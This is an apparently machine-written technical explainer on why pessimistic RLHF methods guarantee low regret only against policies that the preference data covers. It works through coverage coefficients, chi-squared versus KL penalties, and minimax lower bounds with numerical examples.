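# Why pessimistic RLHF guarantees only compete with policies the preference data covers

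## Preference data, reward models and coverage

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's choices between its outputs. Developers use it where nobody can write the objective down. For example, there is no formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers helps more. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three basic steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect comparisons and fit a scoring model to them, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

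The last step has a known weakness. The scoring model is reliable only around the kinds of response that people compared, but training pushes the language model towards whatever scores highest, even if people compared nothing like it. Since about 2020 theorists have studied "pessimistic" methods, which lower the scores of responses that the data gives little information about. They have proved that these methods do nearly as well as any way of responding that the data covers well, but the theorems give no useful bound for ways of responding that it covers poorly. Coverage is defined as a ratio of probabilities.

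### From comparisons to a reward model

Theorists treat a language model as a policy, a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Asking the model the same question twice draws two responses from that distribution.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) describe the standard setup for preference data in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Each prompt x is drawn from a fixed distribution, and a reference model, pi_ref, generates two independent responses to it, a and b. The reference model has usually already learned to follow instructions, and training usually starts from it. A judge picks one of the two responses, so the dataset is a list of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response.

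In practice, labellers may give more than a plain choice between two responses. In Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, they marked their preference on an eight-point scale, which the developers reduced to a plain choice for training. The preferred response is also not necessarily good, since, as Lambert notes, both responses may be wrong and the label records only which one the labeller preferred.

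To turn choices into scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a true reward r(x, a), a single number, and that the judge's choice depends on the difference between two rewards:

P(judge prefers a to b) = sigmoid(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If response a has reward 2 and response b has reward 1, the judge prefers a about 73% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Only differences matter, so adding 5 to every reward for a prompt changes no probability, and the absolute level cannot be determined from comparisons. Very large differences are also hard to measure, because the judge picks the higher-reward response 99.9% of the time when the gap is 7 and only slightly more often when it is 9, so it takes a great many labels to tell the two gaps apart.

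Few people think that human judgement works like this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, presents the model as a local approximation that makes the mathematics tractable, and does not claim that human values are a single number. The model cannot represent a cycle, where a judge prefers a to b, b to c and c to a.

A reward model is a function fitted to these choices, in practice a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a score. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed labels most probable. The loss on each pair is −log sigmoid(score of preferred − score of rejected), which is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred response one point higher and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. Suppose judges see the same two responses 100 times and choose response a 73 times. The loss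 is then smallest when a's score is higher by log(73/27), or 0.99, which is close to the true difference of 1.

Training the policy comes next. The usual objective is the reward model's average score on the policy's own responses, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

average of [fitted reward(x, a) − beta × log(pi(a|x) / pi_ref(a|x))]

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and beta sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method, starts from the same objective but trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

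### Why maximizing a fitted reward finds its errors

Maximizing a reward model can lead to poor choices even when the model is right on average. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) explain why in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* using a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner chooses among options with noisy payoffs. Each option has a true mean reward, each observation adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the learner picks the option with the highest average in the data.

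Suppose a learner chooses among 100 options, all truly worth 0, after seeing one observation of each with standard normal noise. The errors average about zero across the options, but the largest is about 2.5. The learner picks that option, expecting 2.5 and receiving 0. If 99 of the options instead have 10,000 observations each and the last has only one, the 99 averages all fall within a few hundredths of zero, and the single observation beats them about half the time. Even if the last option is truly worth −1, it wins about 15% of the time. Choosing the highest estimate therefore favors options with noisy estimates, which are the most likely to be far too high.

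Policy training runs the same search over an immense number of possible responses, most of which are unlike any that a judge compared. Researchers call the result overoptimization, meaning that true quality falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. Lambert reproduces an early measurement from Anthropic, whose researchers split a preference dataset in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a policy against the first model. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. This test can only catch errors the two models do not share, so it would miss cases where neither half had any data and both models were wrong in the same direction.

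Huang and colleagues distinguish overoptimization from ordinary overfitting. An overfit model has memorized its training examples, so testing it on fresh examples of the same kind reveals the problem. Overoptimization concerns what would happen if the policy gave responses that the dataset does not contain, and testing on fresh examples drawn from the reference model does not show this.

Pessimism is the standard remedy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives a version for the bandit in which the learner computes a confidence interval for each option and picks the option whose interval has the highest lower end. If the lone observation above was 1.0, that option's 95% interval runs from about −1 to 3, while an option with 10,000 observations and an average of 0 has an interval of ±0.02. The pessimistic learner therefore picks the well-observed option.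 Jin and colleagues get the same effect by subtracting from each estimate a penalty that grows with its uncertainty. The drawback is that the learner passes over the rare option even if it is really worth 3, and cannot learn this from its data.

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF is too weak to count as pessimism, even though it also discourages departures from the data. The coverage numbers below show roughly why.

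### Offline and online learning

All of this assumes offline learning, which uses a fixed dataset collected beforehand. Online learning collects new comparisons during training, on responses from the policy as it changes. In the bandit, an online learner would try the promising option a few more times and find out whether it is as good as it looks. Theorists often recommend optimism for online learning, because trying uncertain options lets the learner discover its mistakes.

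Offline learning is useful when experiments are expensive or risky, as in Jiang and Xie's examples of clinical trials and online education. With language models, the obstacles to collecting new data are mostly money and time. Lambert describes a data contract of about $500,000, delivered over six weeks, as a smaller one.

Practitioners often call a method online if it draws fresh responses from the current policy and scores them with the reward model. Theorists would still call this training offline, because no judge sees the responses and so they add no information about the true reward. Large projects often fall between offline and online in the theorists' sense. Meta, for example, collected the preference data for its Llama 2 models in 14 batches.

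### Comparators and regret

To say how good a learned policy is, one needs something to measure it against. Write J(pi) for the average true reward of policy pi, taken over prompts and over the responses pi gives to them. The policy on the other side of the comparison is the comparator, and regret is the difference:

regret = J(comparator) − J(learned policy)

Any policy can serve as comparator. If the reference model averages a true reward of 2.5, the learned policy 3.0 and a careful expert 4.0, the regret is −0.5 against the reference model and 1.0 against the expert. A claim of low regret therefore means little until one knows the comparator. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, fix it as the best possible policy and then assume that the data covers that policy. Huang and colleagues leave it open, so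 that their theorem holds for every comparator at once, with a bound that gets worse as the data covers the comparator less. (Both papers show that pessimism succeeds in cases where maximizing the fitted reward directly does not.)

### The coverage coefficient

The measure that Huang and colleagues use is the average, over the comparator's own responses, of how much more often the comparator gives a response than the reference model does:

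C(pi) = average of pi(a|x) / pi_ref(a|x), with x from the prompt distribution and a from pi

The reference model has C = 1, the lowest possible value. For a policy that always gives the same response to a prompt, the numerator is 1, so C is one divided by the reference model's probability for that response.

| How often the reference model gives the response | C for a policy that always gives it |
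| --- | --- |
| Half the time | 1 / 0.5 = 2 |
| One time in 1,000 | 1 / 0.001 = 1,000 |
| Never | infinite |

The number of comparisons that the guarantees require grows in proportion to C. If a response turns up once in 1,000 draws, for example, a dataset needs about 1,000 draws to contain it once, and many more to support reliable conclusions about it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of how much data such methods need, reports that learning from a fixed dataset is almost as efficient as learning online when C is near 1, but that the required dataset becomes enormous when C is 10,000, even if the reward is a simple linear function of five features.

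The KL penalty grows much more slowly than C as a response becomes rarer under the reference model. If the reference model gives a response one time in 1,000, a policy that always gives it has a KL penalty of beta × log(1,000), or 6.9 × beta, while C is 1,000. At one in a million, the penalty only doubles, to 13.8 × beta, while C goes up a thousandfold.

A natural example for language models is a policy that gives the reference model's responses but keeps only those with some property, such as working code. If 10% of the reference model's responses have the property, C is 10, however long the responses are and however many different ones there are. Always giving one fixed response is an extreme case, and a misleading one for language models, because any particular paragraph has a tiny probability under the reference model, so C is huge. Data can therefore cover good answers of a kind the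 reference model sometimes gives while covering almost no individual answer.

The coefficient is also an average, and a small part of a policy can dominate it. A policy that copies the reference model on 90% of prompts, and on the rest gives a response the reference model would give one time in 1,000, has C = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000, or about 101. Long responses can also make the coefficient large, because a language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and the ratio for the whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. A policy that is twice as likely as the reference model to choose each of 20 tokens is about a million times as likely to write the whole string.

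The sampling policy's support is the set of responses to which it gives nonzero probability. C is infinite outside the support. Huang and colleagues assume that pi_ref gives every response some probability, which is true of a language model that samples from its full distribution. But developers often cut off the least likely tokens when they sample, which gives large parts of the space zero probability. The difference between zero and tiny probability matters little in practice, because a response with probability 10^(−60) is inside the support but will never appear in any dataset.

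C measures response coverage, which treats each response as unrelated to the others. Another measure, feature coverage, allows comparisons of some responses to inform reward estimates for others with shared features.

### Who wrote, who judged, and what is in training

In practice, the source of the responses, the source of the labels and the policy under training can all be different, as these cases from Lambert and Zhu and colleagues show. Discussions of RLHF often conflate the three.

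| Case | Who wrote the responses | Who judged them | Policy in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT | OpenAI's existing models | People | An OpenAI model |
| Synthetic datasets such as UltraFeedback | A pool of various models | A frontier model | Whichever model a developer chooses |
| Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models | Qwen 3 32B (preferred) and Qwen 3 0.6B (rejected) | Nobody: the larger model's response counts as preferred | Olmo 3 or SmolLM 3 |

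Coverage depends on the writers of the responses. The denominator of C(pi) is the probability that the writers would have produced the response, and the formula doesn't include the judge, so a better labeller improves the labels in the dataset but doesn't change C. The writers don't need to be people. Lambert remarks that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, so preference data can contain correctly labelled answers that its judges could not have written. A limit set by coverage therefore differs from a limit set by what people can demonstrate.

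The "true reward" in the theorems is whatever reward generates the labels. If the judge labeling the data favors long answers, as Lambert reports GPT-4 does, then length is part of the true reward, and a policy with low regret is one that scores well under that judge's criteria.

The third row of the table departs from the standard theoretical set-up, in which one reference model writes the responses and is also the starting point for training. Olmo 3 started from its own earlier version and learned from text by Qwen models. A penalty for moving away from the starting point keeps such a policy close to that earlier version, but not necessarily to the responses in the data. Practitioners disagree about how much this matters. The paper on Tülu 3, an earlier open model, concluded that some responses should come from the model in training. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 were instead built on the idea that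 the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than which model wrote them. Their results do not contradict the theorems, which bound the worst case; a particular policy can still do well despite poor coverage.

The guarantees also assume that the distribution of prompts stays fixed. J and C are both averages over the prompts in the data. Suppose one in 1,000 of those prompts is about drug interactions. A policy could get every one of them wrong and lose at most a thousandth of the reward scale in J, so a proof of low regret doesn't rule this out. If a hospital then deploys the model and half the prompts are about drug interactions, the same policy can lose half the reward scale without contradicting the guarantee.

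In a conversation, the prompts shift even if the users stay the same, because from the second turn on they include the model's own earlier replies. A policy that has moved away from the reference model therefore receives prompts that the reference model would rarely have produced. The single-response set-up does not account for this shift. Zhu and colleagues extend their analysis to multi-step problems, where the data has to cover whole sequences of responses.

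## Proofs that a pessimistic learner matches every covered policy

The pessimism proofs come from offline reinforcement learning, where each record contains a measured reward instead of a comparison. Until about 2020, most theorems in that field assumed that the data covered everything a learner might do, for instance that every action appeared in every situation with some minimum probability. Real datasets rarely meet that condition.

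Jin and colleagues dropped the assumption that the data cover every policy. Their learner subtracts a penalty from each estimate, and that penalty only has to be at least as large as the likely error. They proved that the learner's regret against the best policy is at most twice the average penalty on that policy's actions. The factor of two arises because the best policy's estimate may already be too low by the size of the penalty before the learner subtracts the penalty.

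Suppose the best of 100 options in a bandit has 10,000 observations, and another option has only one. Penalties large enough to cover the estimation errors for all 100 options at once are about 0.035 for the best option and 3.5 for the rare one. The regret is then at most 0.07, and the rare option's penalty doesn't affect this bound. The theorem requires the recorded outcomes to come from the environment that the learner will face, but whoever collected them may have chosen the actions in any way, even adversarially.

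*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) proves such a bound using a coverage coefficient, C, for a single policy. If the policy gives one fixed response to each prompt and the data has the same mix of prompts, C is one divided by the probability of the policy's response in the data, at the prompt where that probability is lowest. One step of the proof bounds the loss from responses that the dataset happens to miss. If a prompt and response have probability p of appearing together in each record, the chance that they appear in none of N records is (1 − p)^N. Summing over S prompts gives an expected loss of at most 4SC/(9N), for rewards between 0 and 1. With 100 prompts and 10,000 records, that bound is 0.009 when C = 2 and 0.89 when C = 200.

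### The argument, step by step

Comparisons carry information only about differences in reward, so the version for preferences measures every policy against a fixed reference, such as the reference model. Define the gain of a policy under a reward function r:

gain(pi, r) = average of r over pi's responses − average of r over the reference's responses

The true gain is the gain under the true reward.

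The learner first builds a confidence set of reward functions that are plausible given the labels. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) defines this set as every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the highest. If judges compare two responses 100 times and choose the first response 73 times, a margin of 2 gives a set containing reward differences from about 0.56 to 1.46. With 10,000 comparisons and the same win rate, the range narrows to 0.95 to 1.04. If the labels carry no information about a pair, the set contains every difference that the class of reward functions allows. With a suitable margin, the true reward lies in the set with high probability, provided that the class contains it.

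Next, the learner gives each policy a worst-case gain, the lowest gain under any reward function in the set, and outputs the policy whose worst-case gain is highest. The proof then needs two inequalities:

true gain of learned policy ≥ worst-case gain of learned policy ≥ worst-case gain of comparator

The left inequality holds because the true reward is in the set, and a minimum over a set can't exceed the value at any one member. The right one holds because the learner chose the policy with the highest worst-case gain, and the comparator was among the options. Subtracting from the comparator's true gain gives

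regret ≤ true gain of comparator − worst-case gain of comparator

The right-hand side no longer contains the learned policy. It is the amount by which the comparator's worst-case value falls below its true value, and this depends only on how much information the labels give about the comparator's responses.

The only random event in the proof is whether the confidence set contains the true reward, which doesn't depend on the comparator. If it does, the inequality holds for every comparator, so nobody needs to choose one before training. The guarantee can break if no function in the class matches the judges, for example because their preferences form cycles, since the left inequality can then fail. A larger class is more likely to contain the true reward, but it also leaves more functions in the confidence set, which lowers each policy's worst-case value.

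A small problem from Huang and colleagues illustrates the argument. For its single prompt, the reference model gives response a0 with probability 1/2, two rare responses a1 and a2 with probability 1/(2n) each, and a filler response otherwise, where n is the number of comparisons. The reward class contains two functions, which both assign 0.5 to a0 and 0 to the filler. One assigns 1 to a1 and 0 to a2, and the other does the reverse.

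A dataset of n comparisons contains 2n responses, each with a 1/n chance of being rare, so for large n about 13% of datasets contain neither rare response. In those datasets, the labels fit both reward functions equally well, and the confidence set contains both. The worst-case value of a1 and of a2 is 0, while a0 is worth 0.5 under both functions, so the pessimistic learner picks a0. A learner that chooses one of the two functions and maximizes it has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, it picks a response worth 0.

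### What happens without pessimism

Now consider a greedy learner, which fits one reward function by maximum likelihood and maximizes it. Its regret splits into three parts:

regret = (true gain of comparator − fitted gain of comparator)
 + (fitted gain of comparator − fitted gain of learned policy)
 + (fitted gain of learned policy − true gain of learned policy)

The top line is the error on the comparator, which also limits the pessimistic learner. The middle line is never positive, because the learner maximized the fitted gain. The bottom line is the error on the policy the learner chose. This error can be large for a greedy learner, but it can't be positive for a pessimistic one, because the worst-case gain never exceeds the true gain.

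Jin and colleagues call the estimation error on the learned policy "spurious correlation". The comparator is fixed, so errors on its responses are as likely to be negative as positive. The learned policy depends on the same data as the errors, and a greedy learner chooses it because its estimate is high, so that estimate tends to be too high. Bounding this error in advance requires a bound for every policy the learner might output, so the data must cover all of them. This stronger condition is called all-policy coverage. A single badly covered policy in the class is enough to make the bound useless, even if the data cover an excellent policy thoroughly.

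Zhu and colleagues prove that this failure is real and not just a weakness of the proof technique. Their Theorem 3.9 constructs a problem with four responses, each with three numeric features, where the true reward is the sum of those features weighted by −1, 0.1 and 0.9.

| Response | Features | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a1 | 1, 1, 0 | −0.9 |
| a2 | 1, 0, 0 | −1 |
| a3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| a4 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.1 |

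The dataset has n − 1 comparisons of a1 with a2 and a single comparison of a2 with a3. Response a3 is better than a2 by 1, so the judge picks a2 about 27% of the time. That label is the only direct evidence about the first feature. If the judge picks a2, maximum likelihood typically gives the first feature a positive weight. The fitted score of a1 is then higher than that of a4 by this weight, so the greedy learner picks a1 or a2 and loses at least 1 compared with a4.

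Zhu and colleagues multiply a 0.26 chance of the misleading label by a 0.5 chance that the other labels come out close to their expected proportions. This gives an expected regret of 0.13, above the theorem's figure of 0.1. They state the theorem for every n above 1, but the printed proof covers only n above 500. The greedy learner still fails on smaller datasets, because the weight on the first feature is positive unless a1 wins more than about 80% of a sizeable number of comparisons with a2.

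More data doesn't help, because every additional comparison is between a1 and a2. A pessimistic learner gives a1 and a2 low worst-case scores because the first weight is estimated from only one label. Its regret falls in proportion to 1/√n. It can also estimate a4's reward reliably, even though no judge saw a4, because the comparisons of a1 with a2 measure the second feature.

### Why the bound contains the coverage coefficient

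The argument so far doesn't quantify the comparator's uncertainty. Huang and colleagues do this in their proof with one more inequality. Maximum likelihood gives a reward function that is accurate on the responses in the data. Let ε² be its average squared error on differences in reward between pairs of responses from the reference model. ε² shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

The comparator gives the same responses in different proportions. Its average error is therefore an average over the reference model's responses, with each error multiplied by the ratio pi(a|x)/pi_ref(a|x). The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product, then gives

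average error on the comparator ≤ √(average squared ratio) × √(average squared error) = √C × ε

C is defined as the average of the ratio over the comparator's own responses, which equals the average of the squared ratio over the reference model's responses. Ignoring constants, the comparator's uncertainty is therefore roughly √(C/n), so the required number of comparisons grows in proportion to C.

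### Linear rewards and general reward classes

Zhu and colleagues prove their main guarantee, Theorem 3.2, under the assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Labels must follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the features and weights must have bounded size. The learner's confidence set is a region of weight vectors around the maximum-likelihood fit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most a constant times

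√((d + log(1/δ)) / n) × coverage

if the comparisons determine all the relevant weights. Here coverage is a coefficient for feature coverage, which is larger when the comparisons inform the comparator's features less. The constant grows exponentially with the possible range of rewards. They state the theorem with the best policy as comparator, but remark that any other policy can take its place.

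Theorem 1 of Zhan and colleagues does not require the reward to be a weighted sum. The reward class can be any collection of functions, including neural networks, as long as it contains the true reward and every function in it stays between 0 and a known maximum. The probability that the judge prefers one response over another can be any known increasing function of the difference in their rewards, such as the one in the Bradley-Terry model.

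Their coverage coefficient measures how badly a reward function in the class could err on the comparator, relative to its error on the data. The square of this coefficient is at most the largest ratio of comparator probability to data probability, and can be much smaller when the class is restricted. The regret is proportional to the coefficient, to 1/√n, and to a factor κ (kappa) for how hard it is to infer rewards from choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, κ is about 5 if rewards range from 0 to 1 and about 150 if they range from 0 to 5, because large reward gaps are hard to measure from choices.

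The same theorem has a useful consequence when the comparator is the reference itself. The reference's gain over itself is zero under every reward function, so its worst-case gain is zero too, and the two inequalities become

true gain of learned policy ≥ 0

With high probability, the learned policy is at least as good as the reference distribution that the learner subtracted. The right-hand side of the bound is exactly zero for any amount of data. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend using one of the distributions that produced the data as the reference, so that the learner can't end up worse than its own data.

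If the starting model wrote the responses, this property rules out the form of overoptimization in which training leaves the model worse than it was at the start. The property concerns only the average over prompts, so the learned policy can still be worse on some of them. It also assumes that the learner can compute the reference's average reward exactly. If the learner estimates that average from n samples, the guarantee weakens by an amount proportional to 1/√n.

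Finding the policy with the highest worst-case gain is also computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest a practical version that turns the confidence set into a penalty term, but the theorem applies to the exact search.

### A penalty that practitioners can compute

Huang and colleagues wanted a guarantee for an algorithm that people can run on a language model. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO by replacing the logarithm of pi(a|x)/pi_ref(a|x) with the ratio plus its logarithm. They prove that the resulting policy maximizes its own implied reward function minus two penalties. The first is beta times the chi-squared divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2, where C is the policy's coverage coefficient, so this penalty grows linearly with C. The second is a KL term that makes the one-line change possible.

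Their Theorem 3.1 has four main assumptions:

- The reference model wrote the responses in the data.
- Judges follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- The policy class contains the best policy for the penalized objective.
- The reward differences that the policies imply have a bounded size.

Folding the constants into ε, which is again proportional to 1/√n, the bound for every comparator is

regret ≤ ε√C + beta × C + ε²/beta

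The term ε√C is the uncertainty about the comparator. The term β × C comes from the penalty, which keeps the learner from fully matching the comparator even when the reward estimates are right.

The term ε²/beta accounts for errors on the learned policy. If that policy has coverage coefficient C', its error can be as large as ε√C', but its penalty is about beta × C'. The difference, ε√C' − beta × C', is at most ε²/(4 × beta) for any C'. If ε and beta are both 0.01, that limit is 0.0025. Without the penalty, the bound would depend on C', so the guarantee would require the data to cover every policy the learner might choose.

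A KL penalty grows too slowly to cover the possible error. Suppose a policy always gives a response that the reference model gives one time in 10,000, and ε and beta are again 0.01. The possible error is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, which is the whole reward scale if rewards run from 0 to 1. The KL penalty is only 0.09, while the chi-squared penalty is in the tens.

In the four-response problem above, suppose that n = 10,000, beta = 0.05, and the learner has settled on the wrong reward function, which assigns a reward of 1 to a worthless rare response. A KL-penalized policy gives that response about 69% of the time, even though the reference model gives it one time in 20,000. With the χPO penalty, the policy gives it about 0.05% of the time and gives a0 almost always. A larger beta would protect the KL-penalized policy here, but Huang and colleagues construct a harder problem in which no value of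 beta gives it a good guarantee.

Choosing beta is also difficult for χPO, because the value that minimizes the sum of the three terms, beta = ε/√C, depends on the comparator. The table uses ε = 0.01, which corresponds to 10,000 comparisons with all constants set to 1.

| Beta | Regret bound against a comparator with C = 2 | Regret bound against a comparator with C = 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0071 (best for C = 2) | 0.04 | 1.57 |
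| 0.00071 (best for C = 200) | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 0.01 (chosen without knowing C) | 0.04 | 2.15 |

On a reward scale from 0 to 1, a bound above 1 is uninformative. A developer who sets beta without knowing C still gets a bound for every comparator at once, but it grows with C instead of √C. Huang and colleagues also prove that, when the policy class comes from a class of reward functions containing the true one, some value of beta achieves the √C rate against all comparators at once. But that value depends on every policy's coverage and true reward, and they know of no way to find it from the data.

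### When nobody knows who wrote the data

The χPO theorem requires the reference model to have written the responses. Some datasets, such as UltraFeedback, include responses from proprietary models, and a developer cannot compute the probability that those models would give a particular response. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives a method, PEPO, that does not need these probabilities.

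PEPO divides the dataset into L parts and trains a separate policy on each with a variant of DPO. To generate a response, it weights each candidate by the lowest probability that any of the L policies gives it, and reduces the weight further for uncertain responses. Responses that get a high probability from only some of the policies therefore become rare. To avoid listing all possible responses, PEPO samples from one policy and accepts the sample with a probability that is lower when the other policies disagree. It uses this disagreement to estimate uncertainty, which χPO estimates from the probability ratio.

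The minimum is pessimistic because each policy learns from a separate part of the dataset, which makes their errors independent. If each policy has a one-in-four chance of underrating a given response, the chance that 59 policies all overrate it is 0.75^59, or about 4 in 100 million. The theorem calls for 59 policies when there are a million prompt-response pairs and the allowed chance of failure is 5%. Using more policies than necessary hurts because each one learns from less data.

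The DPO variant must also deal with a constraint of the Bradley-Terry model. The chances that a beats b and that b beats a add up to 1, so a model that underrates one must overrate the other. Barla and colleagues add the possibility of a tie, which lets the model underrate both. Without the reduction for uncertain responses, which builds on these ties, they could prove only a bound with all-policy coverage still in some of the smaller terms.

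Theorem 4.1 of Barla and colleagues bounds the regret against every comparator by a quantity proportional to √(C/n), where C is now defined using the unknown distribution that produced the data. The learner doesn't need to know C either, which removes χPO's difficulty with beta.

But this result covers a much simpler setting. The numbers of prompts and responses must be finite, and the required dataset grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of responses. With 10 prompts and 100 possible responses, this factor is already 100,000. For a language model it is astronomical, so the theorem shows what the method can do in principle and gives no usable figure for a real model. (Barla and colleagues also ran a simplified version on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.)

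Their regret is also measured on reward minus a KL penalty, weighted by beta, for moving away from the starting model. For regret measured on reward alone, the bound against a comparator increases by at most beta times the comparator's KL divergence from the starting model.

### The bound as a floor

Moving the regret bound around gives a statement about the learned policy itself. With a penalty of √(C/n), as in the simplified versions above,

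J(learned policy) ≥ J(pi) − √(C(pi)/n) for every policy pi

Because this holds for all policies at once, the learned policy's value is at least the highest "reward minus penalty" that any policy achieves. The learned policy may not resemble the policy that achieves this maximum.

On a reward scale from 0 to 1, policy A has reward 0.5 and C = 2, so the data covers it well. Policy B has reward 0.9 and C = 200. A third policy follows A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. If A and B never give the same response, the mixture has reward 0.58 and C = 0.64 × 2 + 0.04 × 200 = 9.28. The table shows the value each policy certifies.

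| Comparisons | Policy A | Policy B | 80/20 mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.36 | below zero | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

With 100 comparisons, the learned policy is guaranteed a reward of at least 0.36, up to the allowed chance of failure. B does not raise this bound, even though it is far better than A. With 10,000 comparisons, the guaranteed reward is at least 0.76 because B's penalty has fallen to 0.14. At about 1,000 comparisons, A and B give the same bound, and the mixture gives a higher one. The guarantee is the maximum over every policy in the class, so it can be higher than any entry in the table.

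The property that Zhan and colleagues proved can raise the floor further. If the reference model's reward is 0.4, their learner's reward has a floor of 0.4 with 100 comparisons, above the 0.36 that A provides.

These numbers illustrate how the floor moves, but a developer can't use them to decide how much data to collect, because the actual theorems multiply the penalty by large constants. In Huang and colleagues' bound, the required number of comparisons grows by a factor of about 55 for each unit added to the reward range, and also grows with the size of the policy class. They regard an exponential dependence on the reward range as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model, while Barla and colleagues describe it as a conjecture for offline learning.

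The theorem certifies a minimum value for the learned policy, which may do better. With 100 comparisons, a pessimistic learner could still output a policy worth 0.9, for instance because B shares features with responses that the judges compared, or because the labels happened to favor it. The theorem doesn't guarantee this. Lower bounds address whether a better method could guarantee it from the same data, but they concern the hardest problem in a class, not each particular problem.

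The guaranteed reward can also be far higher than the average reward in the data. In the earlier example, the policy keeps only the reference model's working code, and C = 10. If the reward is 1 for working code and 0 otherwise, then with 1,000 comparisons the simplified bound guarantees the learned policy a reward of at least 0.9, nine times the average of the responses it learned from.

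## Proofs that no offline learner can match poorly covered policies

A minimax lower bound shows that, for a given class of problems and amount of data, every learner has at least a certain expected regret on some problem in the class, whatever its algorithm and computing power. Most of the proofs construct two problems that generate the same or nearly the same data but have different best responses.

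### Two rewards that fit the same labels

The problem from Huang and colleagues that illustrated pessimism also gives the simplest lower bound. Its two possible reward functions, r1 and r2, differ only on the rare responses a1 and a2, each of which has probability 1/(2n) under the reference model. Under r1, a1 is worth 1 and a2 is worth 0, and r2 swaps these values. Under both, the common response a0 is worth 0.5 and the filler is worth 0.

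With n = 10 comparisons, a dataset contains neither rare response with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%, close to the 13% for large n.

When both are missing, the labels fit r1 and r2 equally well, so the learner behaves the same way whichever function is true. If its policy gives a0, a1 and a2 with probabilities p0, p1 and p2, then

reward if r1 is true = 0.5 × p0 + p1

reward if r2 is true = 0.5 × p0 + p2

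The average of these is 0.5 × (p0 + p1 + p2), which can't exceed 0.5. The best response earns 1 in both cases. Every learner loses at least 0.5 on average across the two functions, and therefore at least 0.5 under one of them. The only assumption about the learner is that it sees only the data, so a larger model or a longer search would not change the result. The result also holds for any larger class of reward functions that contains r1 and r2.

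Since 12% of datasets are of this kind, the expected regret at n = 10, averaged over r1 and r2, is at least 0.06. The true value is higher, because a single comparison that includes a rare response is weak evidence about its reward. If a judge compares a1 with a0, a1 wins 62% of the time under r1 and 38% of the time under r2, so a learner that trusts this single label is wrong 38% of the time.

A learner can still match a0, as the pessimistic learner did. The coverage coefficient of a0 is 2, while that of a1 is 2n, where n is the number of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call competing with a1 here "hopeless (information-theoretically)".

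However, the example uses a different problem for each dataset size n, one that is too hard for that size. It does not show that any single problem stays unsolvable as data accumulates. If the reference model is fixed and gives a1 and a2 one time in 20 each, 1,000 comparisons contain about 100 copies of each, and a learner can easily tell r1 from r2.

If the reference model never gives a1 or a2, no dataset contains them, and every learner loses at least 0.5 on average, however many comparisons it has.

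### How the floor depends on coverage

In the four-response example, the learner often has no data on the responses that matter. More commonly, a learner has a little data on them, and Theorem 3 of Zhan and colleagues shows how much regret is unavoidable at a given level of coverage. The theorem covers the class of all problems in which the best policy gives no response more than C times as often as the data does.

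The construction for C of at least 2 has two responses. The rare one makes up a fraction 1/C of the data and has reward 0.5 + x or 0.5 − x, depending on which of two reward functions is true. The common one always has reward 0.5. Only comparisons between the rare response and the common one help identify the true reward function.

With C = 200 and 10,000 comparisons, about 100 comparisons include the rare response. If x = 0.1, the rare response wins each of them with probability 52.5% under one reward function and 47.5% under the other. The observed win rate over 100 comparisons has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so a learner that follows the majority picks the wrong response about 31% of the time. Each wrong pick has a regret of 0.1, so the expected regret is about 0.03. No other rule does better on average over the two functions.

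A larger x makes the functions easier to tell apart, while a smaller x reduces the regret from a mistake. The hardest value is near the smallest x the data can detect, which shrinks in proportion to √(C/n). Zhan and colleagues choose x to suit n and apply Le Cam's method, a standard way to derive a lower bound on error when two problems produce similar data. They prove that for large n, every learner has a regret of at least a constant times √((C − 1)/n) on some problem in the class. Their constants give a lower bound of about 0.007 in the example, a quarter of what the direct calculation gives.

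The upper bound on the pessimistic learner's regret depends on C and n in the same way as the lower bound, so no method can improve on that dependence across the whole class. Any algorithm needs a number of comparisons that grows as C/ε² to guarantee a regret of ε. Once C is about as large as n, x can take its largest allowed value in the proof, 0.5, and the lower bound stops depending on n.

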